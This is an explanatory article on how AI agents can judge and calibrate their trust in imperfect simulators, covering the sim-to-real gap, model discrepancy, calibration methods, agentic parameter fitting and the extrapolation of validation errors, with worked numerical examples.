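# When AI agents should act on simulation results: judging and calibrating trust in imperfect simulators

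## What it means for an agent to trust a simulation

A simulator is any model that a computer can run to predict how a real system will behave, whether somebody wrote it from equations or a computer learned it from data. Engineers simulate a wing before they cut metal, and chemists simulate a process before they fill a tank, because a mistake in a simulation does little harm. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that chooses its own next steps and carries them out with tools. Agents now design robots, write scheduling rules for data centres and pick settings for making drugs, and they test most of their ideas in simulators.

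An agent trusts a simulation when it makes a choice based on the result, such as which design to build, without first checking that result against the real system. This is sometimes sensible, but every simulator leaves something out or gets something wrong, so it can also waste a month or break a machine. The same simulator may be reliable enough for one choice but not for another.

### Propose, simulate, read, decide

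Agents use simulations because real attempts can be slow, resource-intensive or dangerous. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents excel at games, mathematics and coding because attempts take almost no time or resources. But a robot moves in real time, training a machine-learning model can take days, and checking a scientific result can take months. Even quick, easy attempts may be dangerous, as when an agent practises on somebody's live account and moves real money.

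The agent proposes a design, simulates it and reads the result. It then revises the design and simulates again, acts on the result, or asks for a real test, meaning an experiment, measurement or trial on the actual system.

Research on computer systems has a very fast version of this loop. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, studied three open-source frameworks that automate it. A prompt generator describes the problem and includes some earlier attempts, a language model writes new code, an evaluator runs the code on a fixed set of workloads and scores it, and a selector picks which stored attempts go into the next prompt. One of their ten case studies concerns "spot" servers, which cloud companies rent out at 60 to 90% below the normal price and can take back at any moment. The task is to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. After 100 rounds, which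 took about five hours and cost less than $30, the loop produced a scheduling rule that saved on average 6% more than the best published rule.

That 6% saving was measured in a simulator that the inventors of the published rule had written for their own paper. Cheng and colleagues say such loops mostly avoid the real system because its code is often too long for a language model to take in at once and because a simulated run can be orders of magnitude faster. For future work, they propose a cascade that tests a design first with a crude cost model, then in more detailed simulators, and only at the end on the real system.

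Agents can also use a simulator to run controlled experiments. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) connected a team of agents to an industrial simulator of crystallisation, the step in which a drug comes out of solution as solid particles. The agents start from a baseline recipe, change one setting while holding the rest fixed, and compare the two simulated outcomes. In one task, a user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. A language model without the simulator suggested cooling more slowly, at perhaps 3 °C per hour instead of 5.25, to give the crystals time to grow. The agents with the simulator recommended cooling even faster, because the faster of the two rates they had simulated produced the larger crystals.

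The second answer is more specific and rests on a simulated comparison of two cooling rates. But it recommends rates higher than both, and it is only as good as the simulator's model of how crystals form. Xia and colleagues measured correctness by asking two senior specialists how well the answers and reasoning agreed with their own experience. That is a reasonable check on an agent's reasoning, but a weaker test than making a real batch of crystals.

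In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a stock of brick-compatible parts, motors and the option of a 3D-printed piece, and asked them to design small robots that could cross obstacles such as a wall, a rope or a seesaw. People then built the designs that passed in simulation and ran them on a physical copy of the course. Fifteen designs passed in the first simulator, which relied on public data about the parts, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh.

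An agent then asked for bench measurements, compared films of the real runs with the matching simulated runs, and corrected the simulator. Of the new designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 66% also crossed in reality. When a robot failed at one of the two easier difficulty levels, the agent that had designed it received the film and tried again. This raised the share of simulated passes that also succeeded in reality at those levels from 73% to 93%. Real tests stayed scarce. The agents ran 16,427 simulations, while people spent roughly 240 hours assembling, repairing and testing 135 robots.

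The difference between what a simulator predicts and what happens in the real system is the sim-to-real gap. Nehme and colleagues define it for their robots as a probability,

Δ = Pr[Y = 0 | V = 1],

where V is the simulator's verdict, Y is the real outcome, and 1 means that the robot crosses. The gap was 100% for the first fifteen designs and 34% for designs from the corrected simulator. The formula leaves out good designs that a simulator wrongly rejects, and a loop in which people build only what passes will seldom find out about those.

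### Surrogates and world models

The robot simulator runs on a physics engine, which computes motion from the equations of mechanics. Other simulators are learned. A surrogate is a fast approximation, usually learned, of a simulator or an experiment. Yang mentions generative models that emulate molecular dynamics, the step-by-step calculation of how atoms move, and could do so with less computing. A surrogate of this kind can reproduce the errors of the calculation it learned from and add its own.

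A world model is a model, again usually learned, that an agent uses to predict the effects of its own actions. In Yang's definition it has three parts, all estimated from data: the dynamics (which state follows from an action), the reward (how good the outcome is) and the distribution of tasks the agent is likely to meet. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, made one from Google's video generator Veo 2. They trained the generator further on recordings of robots until it could generate the video that a robot's four cameras would record, given the cameras' first images and a planned sequence of arm positions. The robot's control program can then run inside generated video for eight seconds at a time.

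Learned simulators fail in ways that physics engines do not. In one of the generated clips, an object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one. A physics engine may still make other errors, such as giving every tyre too much grip.

### Verification, validation and two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers check simulators in two ways, which the engineering magazine Machine Design explains using the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' terms. Verification checks whether the program correctly solves the equations behind it. Validation compares the program with measurements to check how well it predicts reality. A simulator can pass verification and still be wrong. The first version of the robot simulator assumed that a friction pin holds against a torque of 24.5 newton-millimetres, but a bench test gave 4.5. An engineer could have verified that the code solved every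 equation correctly without discovering that the assumed torque was more than five times the measured value.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as measuring accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses", so a simulator can be called valid only for a stated use. The standard also lets engineers compare a simulator with a more detailed one when they have no measurements. This comparison is useful evidence, but the two simulators may share an error, so the term "validation" is best kept for comparison with observations of the real system.

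The uncertainty that remains after these checks comes in two kinds. NASA defines aleatory uncertainty as variation inherent in the physical system, which can be reduced only by changing the system or how it operates. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more evidence can reduce. The robot builders had to deal with both. No person sets a robot down in exactly the same place twice, so each design had to pass in simulation from the nominal start, from a start shifted by one millimetre, and from a start delayed by 50 milliseconds. The friction between hard plastic and the rods of an obstacle has a definite value, but the agents did not know it. One agent lowered its estimate from 0.39 to 0.30 after watching its robot's wheels spin. When the film did not reveal the cause of a failure, agents could declare a range for the doubtful parameter, and the new design had to pass in at least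 three of five simulations with values drawn from that range.

An agent deciding whether to run a real test needs to know whether the test can reduce its uncertainty. A tilt test on the course boards resolves uncertainty about grip, but testing can't stop the starting position from varying by a millimetre. A sturdier robot would reduce that variation.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" causes confusion in this field because two communities use it differently. Engineers mean adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output agrees better with data, which is more plainly called parameter fitting. NASA gives "tuning" as a synonym, and Xia and colleagues use "calibration" in this sense when they describe their crystallisation model. Forecasters and machine-learning researchers mean agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated events occur. From here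 on, "calibration" has only this second meaning.

To measure calibration, one collects many predictions, groups them by their stated probability, and counts how often the predictions in each group came true. The invented figures below describe an agent that states, for each of 170 designs, the probability that it will work in a real test.

| Stated probability | Designs | Worked in the real test | Observed frequency |
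|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| 70% | 50 | 34 | 68% |
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% |

This agent is close to calibrated in the first three rows and badly overconfident in the last. The last row matters most because an agent that acts only on the designs it is most confident in will choose them from that row. It would expect one in ten of those designs to fail, but three in ten would.

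A well-fitted simulator does not make its user calibrated. After the corrections, the robot simulator reproduced 35 of 38 labelled real runs, which might tempt an agent to put its confidence in the next simulated pass above 90%. The rate on new designs was 66%. (The two figures do not measure quite the same thing: the first includes correctly predicted failures, and most of those runs had also served for the fitting.)

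Calibration on average can also hide errors. The agents in Nehme and colleagues' experiment stated no probabilities, but an agent that gave every simulated pass a 66% chance of holding would have matched the overall record exactly. Yet 77% of simulated passes held at the easiest level, 68% at the middle one and 42% at the hardest, so that forecast would have been too low for easy courses and far too high for hard ones. Proper scoring rules, which grade stated probabilities against outcomes, penalise this fault as well as plain overconfidence.

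### Accurate numbers, right ranking, good enough decision

People who ask whether a simulation is accurate may want to know whether its numbers are right, whether it ranks the options correctly, or whether its result is good enough for the decision at hand. These questions can have different answers. Suppose a simulator of a computer service ignores competition for shared network bandwidth and predicts response times of 100 milliseconds for design A and 110 for design B. If the real network adds 30 milliseconds to both, the predicted times are wrong but the ranking is right, because A is still faster, at 130 milliseconds to B's 140. If A uses the network more heavily, so that the delay adds 40 milliseconds to A and only 10 to B, the ranking is wrong too, because B takes 120 milliseconds and A takes 140. If the service must respond within 125 milliseconds, an agent that picks A in the first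 case has ranked the designs correctly but chosen one that doesn't meet the requirement.

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho et al., 2026) uses the term "decision impact" to distinguish flaws that only distort a simulator's predictions from flaws that change which design comes out best. An error that is the same size for every candidate cancels out in a comparison, but an error that varies between candidates can widen, shrink or reverse the difference between them. The same flaw can also be harmless under one workload and change the decision under another. An agent therefore has to judge how a flaw affects the decision as well as recognise it, and most of the thirteen language models tested judged this poorly even after finding the flaw.

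Choromanski and colleagues compared the video world model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on physical robots. The model ranked eight versions of a control program accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The researchers measured ranking errors with mean maximum rank violation, which finds the largest real difference in success rate between each version and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all versions. A score of zero means the order is entirely correct. For one version tested under four kinds of change to the scene (a new background, small distracting objects, large distracting objects, or an unfamiliar object to pick up), the model ranked the changes by difficulty almost correctly, scoring 0.06.

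A team can use that world model's ranking as it stands to choose which version to try on hardware next. To judge whether a robot succeeds often enough to work unattended, the team would first have to correct the predicted success rates. This is possible because predicted and real rates rise together along a rough line, but finding that line takes real trials. The versions were also harder to rank with unfamiliar objects, because all of them did badly.

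Whether a simulation result is good enough depends on factors outside the simulator. NASA tells its engineers to weigh how serious the consequences of a decision are and how much the decision rests on the simulation. A 66% chance that a toy-sized robot will cross a ramp easily justifies the time a person needs to assemble it, about 80 minutes, but the same chance of success would not justify sending a machine to work near people. Some ranking mistakes also don't matter, because if two designs differ by one millisecond in reality, choosing the worse one loses only one millisecond.

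### When the agent does the analyst's job

Until recently, people made all these judgments, and institutions learned to supervise them. NASA's draft handbook for the standard (NASA, 2026) traces both documents to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after which investigators called for agency-wide improvements in how NASA develops, documents and runs simulations. The handbook assumes that an analyst runs the model, a review team questions the analysis, and a decision maker hears the result with its caveats. Many of the standard's 43 requirements oblige somebody to keep a record, so that the next person can see what the last one did.

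The automated loop shortens this chain or removes it. Cheng and colleagues tested frameworks in which the evaluator's score helps decide which designs seed the next round, and nobody needs to look at anything until the search ends. They expect researchers to spend their time choosing and formulating problems instead. That may well be a better use of researchers' time, but experienced analysts' doubts about suspicious numbers were part of how simulation worked, and analysts seldom wrote all of them down. An agent using a simulator for the first time starts with the simulator's code, its documentation and whatever the language model learned in training.

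Some designers restore the human reviewer's role by assigning it to a second agent. In *Glia* (2025), a system for designing and optimising computer systems, a Researcher agent proposes ideas, runs the simulations and analyses the output, while a Supervisor agent asks questions and either approves the work or suggests revisions. How much protection this review gives depends on whether the Supervisor has information about the simulator's faults that the Researcher lacks, and two agents built on the same language model may well overlook the same faults.

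## Why a simulator can fit its data and still be wrong

When a simulator's predictions don't match measurements, the usual fix is parameter fitting. The robot-building agent did this when it lowered its estimate of friction after watching its robot's wheels spin. Fitting works if a wrong parameter value caused the mismatch. But wheels can also spin because of something the simulator leaves out, such as a tyre bending under load. A lower friction value could still make the simulation match the film, because it would compensate for the missing effect on that obstacle. The same value might make the prediction worse on another obstacle.

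Statisticians use the term model discrepancy for the error that remains in a simulator even when all its parameters have their true values. Climate scientists call it structural error. Parameter fitting can't remove this error, but it can hide it, at least under the conditions that produced the data.

### The Kennedy–O'Hagan equation

Kennedy and O’Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave the problem its standard form. Their title uses "calibration" in the engineers' sense of parameter fitting. In its simplest version, the equation is

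zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

or in words: observation = simulator + discrepancy + noise. Here x stands for the conditions that an experimenter can set or observe, such as a temperature or the slope of a ramp. The parameters θ have fixed values in the real system, but nobody can measure them directly. The function η is the simulator's output for given conditions and parameters. The discrepancy δ is the difference between reality and the simulator's output at the true θ, and it can vary with the conditions. The noise ε differs from one measurement to the next. The original equation also multiplies the simulator's output by an unknown constant, as Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, sets out, but the examples below do without it.

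Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise but leaves the discrepancy unchanged. If an experimenter averages 100 measurements taken under the same conditions, the noise in the average is a tenth of the noise in a single measurement.

Ordinary parameter fitting leaves out δ. It chooses the θ that brings the simulator closest to the data and treats the remaining difference as noise. Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted predictions to account for the remaining uncertainty about θ and to correct for the gap that even the best-fitting parameters leave. They illustrated their method with data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk.

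How much the missing term matters depends on what the parameter is for. A tuning parameter has no meaning outside the simulator, so any value that makes the predictions accurate works. A physical parameter, such as a friction coefficient, has a true value that an engineer may want to know or reuse in another simulator.

### The simple machine

O’Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a talk based partly on work with Brynjarsdóttir, uses an example small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work y. The simulator assumes that work is proportional to effort,

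y = βx,

where β is the rate at which the machine would convert effort if it lost nothing. Its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and similar effects, and the loss grows with effort:

reality(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

At an effort of 1, the simulator with the true β predicts 0.65 and the real machine delivers 0.62, a discrepancy of −0.03. At an effort of 4, the simulator predicts 2.60 and the machine delivers 2.17, so the discrepancy grows to −0.43.

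Suppose an analyst takes noisy measurements spread evenly between x = 0.1 and x = 4 and fits β without a discrepancy term, which means drawing the best straight line through the origin. The first three columns below give O'Hagan's results, and the last two are calculated from them by multiplying by 6 to predict the work at an effort of 6.

| Observations | Fitted β | Standard deviation of β | Predicted work at x = 6 | Standard deviation of the prediction |
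|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.37 | 0.17 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 3.42 | 0.10 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 3.43 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | 3.39 | 0 |
| Truth | 0.65 | | 3.00 | |

More data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong value. The true β is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91. The prediction at x = 6 is 14% too high, and with 91 observations the analyst's stated uncertainty leaves almost no probability for the true output. An agent that needed 3.2 units of work at that effort would approve this machine with near certainty, even though it can't deliver that much.

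The fit would not look suspicious. Between 0.1 and 4, the line with β = 0.571 stays within 0.12 of reality, while the standard deviations in the table imply noise of 0.2 to 0.3 in each measurement. O'Hagan remarks that even for this machine, seeing any curvature takes a lot of data.

Refitting the simulator to different parts of the data is a better check. With unlimited data between 0.1 and 2, the fitted β would be 0.605, and with data between 2 and 6 it would be 0.529. The true conversion rate is the same everywhere, so a fitted value that changes with the range is a sign of discrepancy. An agent can run this check on data it already has, although noise can hide the change in small samples. O'Hagan's estimate from 31 observations between 0.1 and 2 was 0.656, which was almost exactly right by luck.

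Knowing the true β would not correct the prediction either. With β = 0.65, the simulator predicts 3.9 at x = 6, which is further from 3.0 than the fitted line's 3.43. Fitting moves β away from its true value because the wrong value partly compensates for the friction the simulator leaves out.

O'Hagan's second example concerns an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gives its temperature at time t as θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), where θ₁ is the initial heating rate, but the real cooling is not exponential. An analyst with 91 observations from the early heating phase, between t = 0.1 and t = 1, would predict a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0. The real peak is 12.2, at time 2.2. Observations between 0.4 and 4, which include the peak, give the best prediction of it, 11.9 at time 2.5, but the worst estimate of the heating rate, 12.8. The true rate is 10,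 and the early data alone gave 10.6.

### Adding a Gaussian process

To use the full equation, an analyst has to assume something about δ before seeing the data, although nobody knows its formula. Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled it as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Under this distribution, the heights of the curve at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The analyst chooses the mean height, usually zero everywhere, a typical size σ, and a length ℓ that controls how quickly the curve can change. One common choice sets the correlation between the discrepancies at x and x′ to

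exp(−(x − x′)² / ℓ²).

The discrepancies at two points are then almost the same if the points are close together and unrelated if they are far apart. Suppose ℓ = 1 and a very precise measurement gives a discrepancy of −0.2 at x = 4. At x = 4.5, the correlation with the discrepancy at x = 4 is 0.78, so the expected discrepancy is −0.16. At x = 6, the correlation is 0.02, so the expected discrepancy is practically zero and the uncertainty is almost as large as it was before the measurement.

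This explains most of what happens when O'Hagan adds such a term to the simple machine. At x = 1.5, inside the range of the data, measurements on both sides correct the line, and the predictions improve as the data accumulate. At x = 6, more data does not help, because all of it lies below 4. O'Hagan judges the prediction there acceptable because the interval around it is wide, but predictions get worse further out. Far from the data, the method returns the fitted simulator's prediction plus a fixed allowance for discrepancy, while the real machine's losses keep growing.

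The distribution for β becomes much wider and no longer closes in on a wrong value as data accumulate, but the estimate still misses the true value of 0.65. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) reproduces the average estimates from Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's study, which are 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61. Both are further from the true value than the estimate from the plain straight-line fit.

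### Different parameters, same predictions

At x = 2, the real machine delivers 1.18. A β of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12 gives this result, and so does a β of 0.55 with a discrepancy of +0.08. The same calculation works at every x, so for any β, some discrepancy curve reproduces reality perfectly. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, meaning that different parameter values imply the same distribution of observations.

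Unlimited measurements between 0 and 4 would therefore reveal the real curve over that range but not the value of β. This doesn't affect predictions within the range, because every pair of β and matching discrepancy gives the same prediction there, but the predictions differ outside it. If the discrepancy shrinks to zero beyond the data, the two pairs above predict 6.5 and 5.5 units of work at x = 10, while the real machine delivers 4.3.

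The data cannot determine β, so the estimate depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. A Gaussian process with a mean of zero makes small discrepancies more probable than large ones. This favours lines that pass close to the data, and so tends to produce the wrong β again. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017), a theoretical study, cites Tuo and Wu's result that the method's parameter estimates may be unreasonable.

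Tuo and Wu instead define the "true" parameter as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality on average over the range of interest. Data can identify this value, and it is the right one to look for with a tuning parameter. For the simple machine, though, this value is 0.566, which is not the machine's actual efficiency.

Better estimates of the physical value require better knowledge of the discrepancy. O'Hagan repeated the analysis with a Gaussian process constrained so that the discrepancy and its slope are zero at x = 0 and the slope is negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. These conditions mean that the machine is as efficient as the simulator assumes at very low effort, and loses more and more as effort increases. In Li and Xiong's comparison, the resulting estimates are 0.641 with 31 observations and 0.638 with 61, and the improvement came entirely from the added conditions.

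This example is slightly favorable because the first two conditions very nearly restate O'Hagan's definition of β as the slope of the real curve at the origin. Li and Xiong object that conditions on the slope of an unknown function are hard to obtain in practice. To extrapolate, the analyst also has to know how the discrepancy behaves where there are no data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". Engineers have to make the same kind of assumptions when they extend measured errors beyond the conditions they tested.

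### Splitting the discrepancy in two

Li and Xiong tried to manage with rougher knowledge. They look at the gap between reality and the simulator for every value of θ, including wrong ones, and split it into two parts:

gap(x, θ) = a(x) + b(x)(θ − θ*),

where θ* is the true value. The first part, a(x), is the intrinsic discrepancy, which remains when θ is right. The second is the parametric discrepancy, which disappears when θ is right. The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, so it assumes that the gap changes in proportion to the error in θ. To fit it, an analyst runs the simulator with many values of θ under the conditions of each experiment and subtracts each result from the measurement.

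The split alone does not make θ* identifiable, because an analyst can shift θ* and adjust a(x) to compensate. Li and Xiong therefore require the analyst to fix the average of a(x) in advance, over the whole range or a chosen part of it. They also assume that b(x) does not average to zero there, and prove that only one θ* fits under these two conditions. They acknowledge that choosing a different average gives a different θ*, which may not be the physical one.

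By default, they assume that the discrepancy averages zero. For the simple machine, this gives an estimate of 0.574, hardly better than the straight line's. The assumption fails because friction only reduces the work done, so its effects can't cancel out. Assuming a zero average only between x = 0.2 and x = 1, where the simulator is nearly right, gives 0.629.

A falling ball shows the same pattern. The simulator ignores air resistance, and the analyst uses it to estimate the acceleration due to gravity, which is 10 in this example. The closest-fitting value is 7.41, and the default assumption gives 7.76. Assuming that the simulator is right on average during the first half-second, before the ball has picked up much speed, gives 8.94. Only the exact average discrepancy over the whole fall gives 10, and computing that average requires already knowing the true acceleration.

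*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026; the same Xiong but a different Li) presents a later, Bayesian version of the method, which returns a probability distribution for θ* instead of a single estimate. This version adds a residual term for gaps that do not grow in proportion to the error in θ. The term and its slope are zero at θ*, and the term must average to zero over each region the analyst chooses. In one simulated example with 11 observations, adding the term cut the mean squared error of the estimate about 38-fold compared with the earlier method.

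In every simulated example, the true parameter lies exactly in the middle of the range that the method searches, so a method biased towards the middle would also score well. In one example, the estimate barely moved when the researchers fixed the average discrepancy at wrong values. It should have moved, because that average is part of what defines θ* in their model, but they take the stability as a strength. Examples with the true value off-centre would help to show whether the method is robust or biased towards the middle.

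Their industrial test is more persuasive because it requires predictions outside the data. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints the finest patterns on computer chips using light reflected by mirrors made of many thin layers. Heat makes the layers diffuse into one another, so the mirrors reflect less light. A simple simulator describes this loss with two unknown parameters, one for how well a barrier layer blocks diffusion and one for how strongly diffusion responds to temperature. It omits, among other things, uneven layers and sudden changes as stress is released.

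The researchers had 100 measurements, taken at temperatures from 250 to 500 degrees. They fitted five methods to the data up to 400 degrees and used them to predict the rest, because high-temperature experiments are expensive and can damage the samples. Each method also gave intervals that should contain 90% of the measurements above 400 degrees.

| Method | Root mean squared error above 400 degrees | Measurements inside the 90% intervals |
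|---|---|---|
| Closest-fitting parameters (Bayesian projected calibration) | 0.113 | 0% |
| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Bayesian decomposition without the residual term | 0.028 | 100% |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | 0.023 | 60% |
| Bayesian decomposition with the residual term | 0.011 | 100% |

The orthogonal Gaussian process is a variant of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method that restricts the discrepancy to shapes that a small change in the parameters could not reproduce. Both it and the closest-fitting method gave narrow distributions for the two parameters, but one method's intervals missed every measurement and the other's missed 40%. The plain Kennedy–O'Hagan method left the parameters almost undetermined, but its intervals covered the measurements. An agent that took a narrow parameter distribution as a sign of reliability would have trusted the two methods that predicted poorly.

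The new method had the smallest error by a wide margin. Its intervals were probably wider than necessary, since they covered 100% of cases when they should have covered 90%. These results come from one split of one dataset from a Chinese lithography company, which the researchers altered for confidentiality. The mirrors' true parameters are unknown, so the accurate predictions are only indirect evidence that the method found them.

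### Agents that fit parameters themselves

Language-model agents now fit parameters too, using few simulator runs. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) used a language model running on a local workstation to fit a simulator of how anal cancer develops in a population. The ten unknown parameters are the yearly probabilities, one for each age group, that a precancerous lesion will heal by itself. The researchers call the simulator a grey box because an analyst can read all its code but cannot easily predict the combined effect of several parameters.

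Before the fitting starts, a language model summarises the code. In each round, the agent sees its earlier guesses and the resulting errors in each age group, then proposes ten new values with a short written reason. A separate program runs the simulator. The agent's median error after 16 runs was about 27 times lower than that of BAxUS, a strong conventional optimiser, after 110 runs.

The procedure includes no discrepancy term, so it tries to close every gap between simulated and published cancer rates by changing parameters. The resulting fit was very close, but the healing probabilities swung up and down between neighbouring age groups, which makes no clinical sense. The conventional optimisers had the same problem. When the researchers told the agent in plain language that healing must not become more likely with age, the swings disappeared but the fit worsened, with the agent's error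 rising to about the level of BAxUS.

The added rule is prior knowledge about θ and does not cover what the simulator leaves out. Health economists use such models to compare the costs and benefits of interventions, and an intervention can put the population in conditions that the published rates do not cover. A parameter that has absorbed some of the simulator's error may then produce misleading results.

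In *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026) let an agent adjust up to 12 parameters of a simulator of the universe until it reproduces a target curve of how strongly matter clusters at different scales. The agent can read the simulator's code, a guide with experts' rules of thumb and its own notebook, and it can first try ideas on an approximation that needs less compute. It reached the target after a median of 8.5 full simulations, compared with 17.5 for a conventional optimiser.

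The target curve came from the same simulator, run with hidden parameter values, so there was no model discrepancy to find. The paper's "discrepancy metric" measures only how far a simulated curve is from the target. Even with a perfect simulator, some parameters ended further from their true values than they had started, in runs that matched the target. The agent usually changed only two to five of the twelve parameters, and several combinations of parameters produce the same curve. Tirapongprasert and Ho attribute this ambiguity to the physics of the curve, and another optimiser would face it too.

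With real observations, the simulator's own errors would add to the mismatch. The loop stops when the remaining mismatch is no larger than the expected noise. If the simulator cannot match the sky that closely even with the true parameter values, this rule will keep an agent adjusting the parameters until they compensate for the simulator's error or the computing budget runs out.

Neither procedure includes a step where the agent lists what its simulator omits, but both would allow one. An agent that reads the code can list missing effects, and Gómez-Guillén and colleagues have shown that a plain sentence is enough to constrain the agent's search. A discrepancy term would also need some statistical methods, but the knowledge behind it can be very simple. For the simple machine, it would be enough to know that friction losses are almost zero at low effort and grow as effort rises. Imposing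 conditions like these moved the estimate of β from 0.535 to 0.641.

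## How engineers decide whether past tests cover a new case

A simulator can be called accurate only for specified conditions. For example, the line fitted to the simple machine was close to reality over the measured range but too high beyond it. Engineers therefore track two sets of conditions. The validation domain is the set under which somebody has compared the simulator with experiments. The application domain is the set for which people will use its predictions.

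If a planned use falls among conditions that somebody has tested, the errors recorded in those tests are a fair guide to the error to expect. This is harder to check when a simulator has several inputs. Suppose engineers have tested the simulator of a cooling system on hot, dry days and on cold, wet ones. A hot, wet day is within the tested ranges of both temperature and humidity, but nobody has tested the combination. An agent that only compares each input with its tested minimum and maximum would wrongly treat that day as covered. A design with ten adjustable settings has 1,024 combinations even if each setting can only be high or low, so most of what an agent proposes will be some distance from any test.

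Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, give engineers four choices when the application domain is larger than the tested domain. Engineers can ignore the simulator's error and use the prediction unchanged, or refit the parameters to the tests they have. They can also extrapolate the measured error to the new conditions and add it to the prediction as uncertainty. The fourth choice is to run new experiments under those conditions, which gives the best evidence, but the decision has to justify the expense.

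*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) says that engineers usually either ignored the mismatch between simulation and test or refitted the simulator to reduce it. Roy and Oberkampf think it more honest to measure the mismatch and carry it forward into new predictions. Refitting improves agreement with old tests, but it also changes the simulator, and nobody has yet measured the changed version's accuracy on new data.

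### The area validation metric

Before engineers can apply a simulator's past error to a new case, they need to measure it. Repeated experiments give different results, and a simulator run many times with slightly different inputs gives a spread of predictions, so subtracting a single prediction from a single result isn't enough. The area validation metric compares the two spreads.

For any value x, let F(x) be the share of simulated results at or below x, and let Sₙ(x) be the share of the n measurements at or below x. Both curves climb from 0 to 1 as x increases, and the measured one climbs in steps, one for each measurement. The metric is the area between the curves:

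d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx.

The area, d, has the same units as the quantity itself, so an error in thrust is given in newtons. Suppose a simulator predicts 100 N every time and four measurements give 96, 98, 101 and 105 N. The averages agree, but d is 3 N, the average distance between the measurements and the prediction. If the simulator had been always too high or always too low, d would be the difference between the two averages.

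The metric works with very few measurements and requires no assumption about the shape of either distribution, but it has two weaknesses. First, it counts scatter in the measurements as simulator error even if the scatter comes from the measuring instrument, as it might in the example. Second, when engineers know an input only as a range, the simulator's prediction becomes a band of possible curves. Measurements that fall inside the band give d = 0, so imprecise inputs make a simulator look better. The low score is useful only if every later prediction includes that imprecision as a wider range.

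### Extrapolating the error of a nozzle

Roy and Oberkampf illustrate the third choice with a nozzle whose thrust depends on the pressure of the gas fed into it. Their hypothetical experiments cover pressures from 1 to 3 megapascals (MPa), and the engineers want to predict the thrust at 6 MPa.

| Pressure (MPa) | Area metric d (N) | Fitted line (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| 1.5 | 25.0 | 24.1 |
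| 2.0 | 24.0 | 25.4 |
| 2.5 | 26.2 | 26.7 |
| 3.0 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| 6.0 | not tested | 35.6 |

The line is the ordinary least-squares fit to the five errors, 20.28 + 2.56p, where p is the pressure. At 6 MPa it gives 35.6 N. The next measured error would not fall exactly on the line, so the engineers add the half-width of a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain one new value of d:

P = t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (p − p̄)² / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²).

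Here s is the typical scatter of the points about the line, 1.11 N, and t is 3.18, the multiplier for 95% confidence with five points and two fitted coefficients. The last term under the root grows with distance from the average tested pressure p̄ (2 MPa). P is 3.9 N in the middle of the data and 9.7 N at 6 MPa. The engineers therefore apply a total allowance of 35.6 + 9.7 = 45.3 N on each side of the simulator's prediction.

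Roy and Oberkampf add 36.8 N for numerical error to the 45.3 N allowance for the simulator's own error, and suppose that the nozzle must deliver at least 2,600 N. The chance of falling short is then between 0 and 22%. They give a range because some of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and they do not assign probabilities to it. Their other figures imply that the upper limit would drop below 5% without the 45.3 N, so an engineer who ignored the simulator's own error might well approve a nozzle that another would send back for tests.

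### Where the extrapolation could fail

The calculation assumes that the error keeps growing along a straight line up to twice the highest tested pressure. Five points can't establish that, because a quadratic curve fits them about as well and gives an error of 55 N at 6 MPa, more than the whole allowance of 45.3 N. The prediction interval accounts for scatter about a straight line, but not for the possibility that the true relation is curved.

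Extrapolating from past tests is even less reliable when a new physical effect appears. Roy and Oberkampf's second hypothetical case is a wind tunnel in which air accelerates to eight times the speed of sound and cools sharply. Below 80 kelvin the air can condense and damage the tunnel's contents, and the simulator predicts 85.3 kelvin. Tests at 7, 10 and 12 MPa give errors of 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 kelvin, but the engineers want to run the tunnel at 20 MPa. Because the errors shrink as pressure rises, the fitted line gives an error of 2.30 kelvin there, below any measured error, and the interval around the line adds 0.97 kelvin. The same line would reach zero error at about 58 MPa, which is not credible.

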